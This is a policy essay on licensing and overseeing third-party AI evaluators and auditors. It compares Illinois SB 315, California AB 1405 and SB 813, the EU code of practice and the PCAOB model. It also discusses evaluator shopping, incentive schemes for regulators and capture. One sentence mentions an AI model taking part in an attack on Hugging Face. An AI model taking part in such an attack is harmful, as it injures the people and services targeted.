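A developer that can pick its favourite report is more likely to get a faulty system approved with three evaluators than with one. It can hire them one at a time and stop at the first favourable report, as banks could do with credit rating agencies. With ten independent evaluators to try, a faulty system would eventually pass 89 per cent of the time.

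If approval from any one evaluator is enough, a faulty system passes more often when the evaluators make different mistakes, because the developer has more chances to find one who missed the fault. A government that encourages many different evaluators without restricting the developer's choice could therefore end up with weaker oversight than before. The same variety is very valuable when any one evaluator can block a system, because one may catch a fault that the others missed.

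Whether one evaluator should be able to block a release depends on the harm at stake. If 10 of 100 systems are faulty and the evaluators' errors are independent, a majority vote lets through about one faulty system and stops between two and three sound ones. Giving each evaluator a veto lets through almost no faulty systems but stops about 24 sound ones. The veto is better only if releasing a faulty system does more than about 23 times the harm of wrongly stopping a sound one. That could easily be true of a model that might help someone start an epidemic, but probably not of one that might misquote a refund policy.

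These calculations treat a verdict as final, but evaluators can often find out why they disagree. If 95 per cent on GSM8K had been the threshold for a dangerous ability, Singapore and Britain would at first have put Llama below it and outvoted the United States. Averaging the scores would not have helped, because the average, 93.7 per cent, was also below the threshold. But after the institutes read each other's code, Singapore corrected its score, and the majority would have gone the other way.

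Voting also makes little sense when evaluators have different expertise. If a biologist finds that a model gives working instructions for a pathogen, two computer security firms that found nothing wrong shouldn't be able to outvote her.

### Which mixes reduce error?

A second evaluator helps most if its funding, methods and evidence differ from the first's. Two nonprofits with the same donors, AI grader and developer-supplied transcripts could easily make the same mistake. A government institute with its own secret test questions would add more to METR's work than another nonprofit that copied METR's methods. Different funding alone is not enough, because a public institute and a private firm can still use the same faulty test.

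Evaluators who all use the same testing system produce results that are easier to compare, but they also share its flaws. They could run a small common test to make their scores comparable and spend the rest of their time on their own methods. They could also agree on what counts as a serious fault in an AI system without agreeing on how to look for one. It would be worth having at least one team run the common test's questions on different software, as the three institutes did in 2024 when they used two testing platforms.

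Most subjects probably don't need two full evaluations. A regulator could divide routine work among specialists and pay for overlapping work only where a missed fault could be catastrophic. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an organisation lacking some of the skills for an audit hire subcontractors or join a consortium. That fills gaps in expertise, but a consortium that publishes a single agreed verdict still provides only one opinion. Having several evaluators cover the most dangerous subjects need not spread secrets widely, because each can write its own questions and keep them from the others.

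No mix of evaluators is safe if developers can keep seeking evaluations until they get a verdict they like. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this. The institutes that tested Llama discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. A regulator could combine these ideas and still let developers seek second opinions. It could require developers to register every outside evaluation before it starts, and evaluators to send the regulator every result, including results from evaluations that the developer ends early.

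If one evaluator reported a serious fault, the developer would have to fix it or show with evidence that the finding was wrong before releasing the model. The evaluators should write down their findings before they see anyone else's, and compare their methods and transcripts afterwards. Otherwise, the second evaluator might simply adopt the first one's conclusion, and the regulator would have paid for a second evaluation without getting an independent one.

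## Who should license and check the evaluators?

A regulator that sends two evaluators to a developer still needs a way to tell whether either is competent without repeating all their work. Most proposals therefore have two levels of oversight. Private bodies examine the developers, and a public body decides which private bodies may do this work, reviews some of their files and punishes those that do it badly.

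Stein and colleagues' staff counts suggest that the public body needs fewer people to license and check evaluators than to test every model. But those people have to be good enough to recognise a shallow evaluation when they read one.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version of this design in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They think legislatures know too little about AI to write detailed rules, while an industry that regulates itself doesn't answer to voters. Their scheme has four steps:

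1. The government sets outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators, which can be companies or nonprofits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods would achieve those outcomes.
3. Every developer must buy regulation from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The government checks whether the outcomes are met, and takes away the licences of regulators that fail.

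A private regulator in this scheme does more than an auditor, because it also writes the detailed rules. One might require yearly inspections of car makers, while another might monitor every car through its software. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will lead regulators to invent cheaper and better methods.

Credit rating agencies competed too, and their ratings got worse. Hadfield and Clark answer that a lenient regulator would miss its targets and lose its licence. That could work for cars, because a city with thousands of them soon has accident figures, but it works badly for rare disasters. If a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year under a good regulator and a 3 per cent chance under a poor one, the good regulator has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record after five years and the poor one has an 86 per cent chance. The government would have to judge regulators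 on something it can measure sooner, such as how often a developer's safeguards fail in the government's own tests.

### Rewarding regulators for staying alert

A private regulator also needs a reason to keep checking developers carefully once it has a licence. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this with evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. In the paper's model, developers can work safely or cut corners, and regulators can pay for better detection or save the money.

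A government could reward regulators with a "bounty" or a "vigilant" incentive. A bounty pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. A vigilant incentive pays it every time, unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

Bounties can fail because developers adjust to the regulator they face. In an invented example, a developer behaves well under a careful regulator and cuts corners under a careless one. Being careful costs £2 million a year, the reward is £10 million, and a careless regulator catches 30 per cent of unsafe behaviour. The government discovers half of what the regulator misses.

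| | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer does | Works safely | Cuts corners |
| Regulator's earnings with a bounty | −£2 million | £3 million |
| Regulator's earnings with a vigilant incentive | £8 million | £6.5 million |

A careful regulator deters developers from breaking the rules, so it never earns the bounty for catching violations. Other regulators see that being careful earns them nothing and become less careful, and developers go back to cutting corners. The vigilant incentive instead rewards the careful regulator for a year in which nothing went wrong.

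But the second scheme depends on the government finding the misses. Without a way to find them, it would pay careful and careless regulators the same. In the example, the careless regulator would earn more again if the government found fewer than about 29 per cent of the misses. The government could find more by repeating some tests, investigating incidents, or giving evaluators models with planted flaws.

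### How the PCAOB inspects accountants

The big American accounting firms reviewed one another until 2002, when Congress responded to the Enron scandal by creating a public body to oversee private auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, appoints its five members and approves its rules and budget. Listed companies and brokers must pay a fee to fund the PCAOB, so the accounting firms it oversees can't cut its income.

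A firm must register with the PCAOB before it may audit a listed company. Inspectors make yearly visits to firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and visit other firms at least once every three years. They review some audits that look risky and others picked at random. They read the working papers and question the audit team to judge whether it collected enough evidence for its opinion, but they don't normally redo the audit. They also look at how the firm trains and supervises its staff.

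The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in audits without naming the clients. It keeps its criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. It can also fine a firm or ban it from auditing listed companies.

Inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence in 46 per cent of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because inspectors look for risky ones. A gap in the evidence also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Both rates are still high for a profession with a century of practice and detailed standards.

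There is decent evidence that inspections improve audits. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom the PCAOB could not inspect because foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. Countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' profit announcements after the PCAOB began inspecting those companies' auditors, presumably because investors trusted the numbers more.

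The PCAOB has been much slower to punish. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 808 seriously defective audits by the four biggest firms in the board's reports up to 2019, but only 18 enforcement cases against those firms or their staff.

A similar board for AI could read an evaluator's transcripts and see how many attacks the team tried, what tools it gave the model and when it stopped. A contract can't easily specify how hard an evaluator must search, but another specialist can often tell from the files how hard it did. The board would also have few enough files to review every audit instead of a sample. If six developers each had four audits a year, there would be 24 to review. But the board would lack an agreed standard for how much evidence is enough.

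### Accreditation and levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create such a board for AI. It would be a nonprofit. The government would approve its standards, and the board could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They hope it could change its methods as fast as a private organisation while having the legitimacy of a public one.

Auditors could be firms or nonprofits. They would be accredited in tiers, with endorsements for particular subjects, so a team might qualify to examine computer security but not biological risks. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. The auditor, not the developer, could choose the measures and criteria. A developer could correct factual mistakes in a draft but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives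 would see the full report. Regulators would also see it in some cases, and the public might get a summary.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how far to trust an audit:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor mostly examines particular systems and relies heavily on what the company provides.
- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, and covers risks across the company.
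- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take even less for granted. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. A company that hid an embarrassing test result could probably pass an AAL-1 audit, yet a customer who sees "Level 1" on a website may assume that the model passed something difficult. The label is most useful if readers know what the audit leaves out.

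The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, is narrower and sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. An evaluator can cite it when a developer offers worse terms, but the forum has no legal power over evaluators who ignore it. A licensing body could strengthen AEF-1 by making its conditions part of every licence.

### Illinois requires an audit but licenses nobody

Illinois was the first American state to require third-party audits of frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). From January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year.

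The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on "frontier AI frameworks". The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, an earlier text of the law, defines a framework as the developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. So the developer largely writes the rules that the auditor checks it against. A company that promised little could pass more easily than one that promised a lot and fell slightly short.

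Under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the auditor must be independent and experienced and have access to the material it needs, but it doesn't need a licence. The developer removes what it considers trade secrets or security risks from the report, sends the rest to the state and publishes it with a summary. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. The developer must keep that version while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so investigators might obtain it later through a court.

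Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest developer the law covers, $3 million is at most 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 3 per cent under the EU's AI Act.

### California licenses auditors but requires no audit

California did roughly the opposite. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to have an audit, despite the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

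The first law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its published safety framework would probably count, because another California law requires developers to follow their frameworks. Tests for dangerous abilities probably wouldn't count if a developer commissions them for its own purposes.

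To register, an auditor submits its contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure, but doesn't have to pass a test. The rules on independence are more demanding. An auditor can't take a job if it has a financial or business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, and it can't audit its own work. Accenture might have trouble meeting the first rule because it sells consulting built on Claude.

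A draft of the law barred auditors from accepting a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but legislators weakened this rule. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore write a favorable report and apply for a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends.

The auditor gives its report to the company, not to the state. The register includes a way to report misconduct, and the state's Government Operations Agency may investigate and remove an auditor from the register or refer it to the attorney general. But if an audit is lenient, the company and the auditor may both be content, and nobody else will have read the report. The person most likely to complain is one of the auditor's employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

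The second law, SB 813, lets an auditor apply for the higher status of independent verification organisation. The agency must set criteria that cover applicants' expertise, staff and independence, and applicants must disclose the tests and methods they propose to use. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) includes conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity among the reasons for suspending a verification organisation. The developer may pay the organisation market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

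Verifiers must also have no "operational" dependence on the company they assess. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, for a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If OpenAI had refused, METR would have had to find the money or use another model. The agency will have to decide whether this kind of support counts as dependence.

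Each year, a designated verifier must report its methods, management and funding to the agency and the legislature, but not its findings about any developer. Neither law requires the agency to inspect a sample of finished audits, as the PCAOB does. The agency would be wise to build such inspections into its suspension procedures.

A developer's main reason to hire a verifier is that an audit might help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Earlier drafts of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered developers more protection. Under those drafts, the attorney general would have licensed private bodies for three years at a time to certify models. One draft would have given a developer with a certified model a defence against injury claims, and a later draft would have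 presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. This was closer to Hadfield and Clark's market, though developers would have joined it by choice.

Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward on 18 September. The agency must now publish its criteria for verifiers by May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, and open the register that year.

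### Europe and the White House

The EU's code of practice asks developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to bring in independent external evaluators in addition to doing their own testing. A developer can skip the external evaluation if it shows that a model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches properly and finds nobody qualified. Evaluators need expertise in the subject, technical skill and good security, but the developer decides who meets these conditions. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, the law behind the code.

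A company that broke its promise under the White House accord to work with an outside auditor or evaluator might embarrass itself but would not be breaking the law.

| Rule | Status | Who licenses? | Who selects? | Who gets the full findings? | What can follow a bad report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Nobody | The developer | The developer; the state gets a redacted copy | A fine of up to $3 million, if the developer broke the law |
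| California AB 1405 | Law, with compulsory registration from 2029 | The state registers auditors | The developer | The developer | No penalty for the developer under this law |
| California SB 813 | Law, with voluntary designation | The state designates verifiers | The developer | The law gives the state no right to them | No automatic penalty |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law | Nobody | The developer | The developer; the AI Office gets available reports, subject to confidentiality | An investigation or fine under the AI Act |
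| White House accord | Voluntary | Nobody | The company | Nobody outside has a legal right to them | No legal penalty |

The developer selects the evaluator under all of these arrangements. None of them gives a public body both the power to license an evaluator and an automatic right to read all of that evaluator's findings.

### Proposals that would go further

Newsom's order also asked for advice on stronger rules, including whether frontier developers should have verifiers working inside their laboratories, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reported. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Hadfield was one of its four expert advisers.

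The report recommends that the state license verifiers and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical skill. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set the baseline standards. California would then both license verifiers and require audits, and state officials might also assign the auditors.

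The state could also order an immediate shutdown if an audit found a system dangerous and its developer refused to contain it. The recommendations cover only catastrophic risks, which state law currently defines as single events that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. CalMatters reported that supporters expect licensed auditors to make it easier to test for other harms later. California's legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

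DLA Piper describes a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license verifiers and large developers would hire them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. It has some support from both parties, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called in September for a committee vote on it, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

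### Who might capture the licensor?

A licensing body can become too close to the evaluators it licenses, or to the developers. Experts are scarce, and those who know enough to write the criteria often have a stake in them. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, had "hopes of becoming" one of the private certifiers in the early draft, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo, that might need accreditation under its proposals. SB 813 also requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, along with safety experts.

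The PCAOB had this problem despite its secure funding. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of the people involved had moved from the PCAOB to KPMG, and one who still worked at the PCAOB was looking for a job at KPMG. KPMG staff used the lists to review the working papers for those audits. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty, partly for this.

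Defenders of licensing can reply that a licensor has less to gain from leniency than an evaluator does. A body funded by a compulsory fee doesn't lose income when it revokes an auditor's licence. It can also publish the reasons for its decisions and make its inspectors wait before joining a firm they have inspected. These measures would reduce the risk, but they don't protect the licensor from politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the plan.

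### Will audits become box-ticking?

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries that developers may test models for show, to reassure the public. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this, but a requirement can also encourage the minimal effort that Matt O'Shaughnessy warned about. The Illinois audit seems especially vulnerable to this, because an auditor could confirm that every document in the developer's framework exists without learning whether the safeguards work.

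Inspectors should check auditors' work as well as their paperwork. They can read the transcripts, or give the auditor a model with a planted flaw, to find out whether the auditor really examined the model. AB 1405 helps a little by requiring auditors to list what they did not assess and any important evidence they could not get. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that evaluators share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality. That would be cheaper than an inspection, but AB 1405 doesn't require an auditor to show its report to anyone except the developer.

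### What happens to small evaluators?

A licence takes money and time, which large firms can spare more easily. If applying takes £200,000 of staff time, that is a fifth of the yearly income of a £1 million research group but negligible for Accenture. California's law also gives licensed accountants an easier route that is not open to university groups, even those that know far more about AI. Accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and reporting by following their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

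DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, counted more than 600 small accounting firms that stopped auditing listed companies after Congress created the PCAOB. On average, the firms that left had done worse work than those that stayed, and their former clients got better audits afterwards.

So losing small providers isn't always bad, but it may be worse in AI evaluation, where a small specialist such as SecureBio can be among the best at its subject. The endorsements that Brundage and colleagues propose would let such a group qualify for biology alone. The state could also waive the group's fees, or let it work under a larger licence holder that takes responsibility for the parts the group can't do. AB 1405 already limits registration fees to the cost of running the scheme.

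### Is it too early to license anyone?

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 as premature. It argued that California was creating official verifiers before deciding which uses of AI need verification, and that the state might favour particular methods before anyone knew whether they worked. It also complained that applicants need no minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independent proof that their methods are sound.

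The association's members would mostly prefer not to face audits, and it recommends risk management programmes and impact assessments that companies carry out themselves. But its criticism of the criteria is fair, because a state designation gives an evaluator authority, and courts and customers may trust the evaluator more than the science justifies. The association also thinks companies may feel they have to buy voluntary audits to protect themselves in court, which would spread immature methods further.

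Waiting to license evaluators also has risks. Developers already hire evaluators who use these same methods, and publish the results. Without a licensing body, nobody is responsible for finding out which evaluators are incompetent or have hidden conflicts of interest. A licensor can already check for conflicts, security and honest record-keeping, although researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities.

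The main danger is that people will take a licence to mean more than it does. Early drafts of SB 813 would have protected developers of certified models from some lawsuits, which required more confidence in testing than the AI Security Institute had in 2024. The final law is safer because an audit doesn't decide the outcome of a lawsuit. California could reduce the risk further by licensing evaluators for particular tasks. A group might get a two-year licence to run a held-out biology test and report the score, but not to declare a model safe. To renew it, the group would have to find enough of the flaws the state had planted in a trial model.
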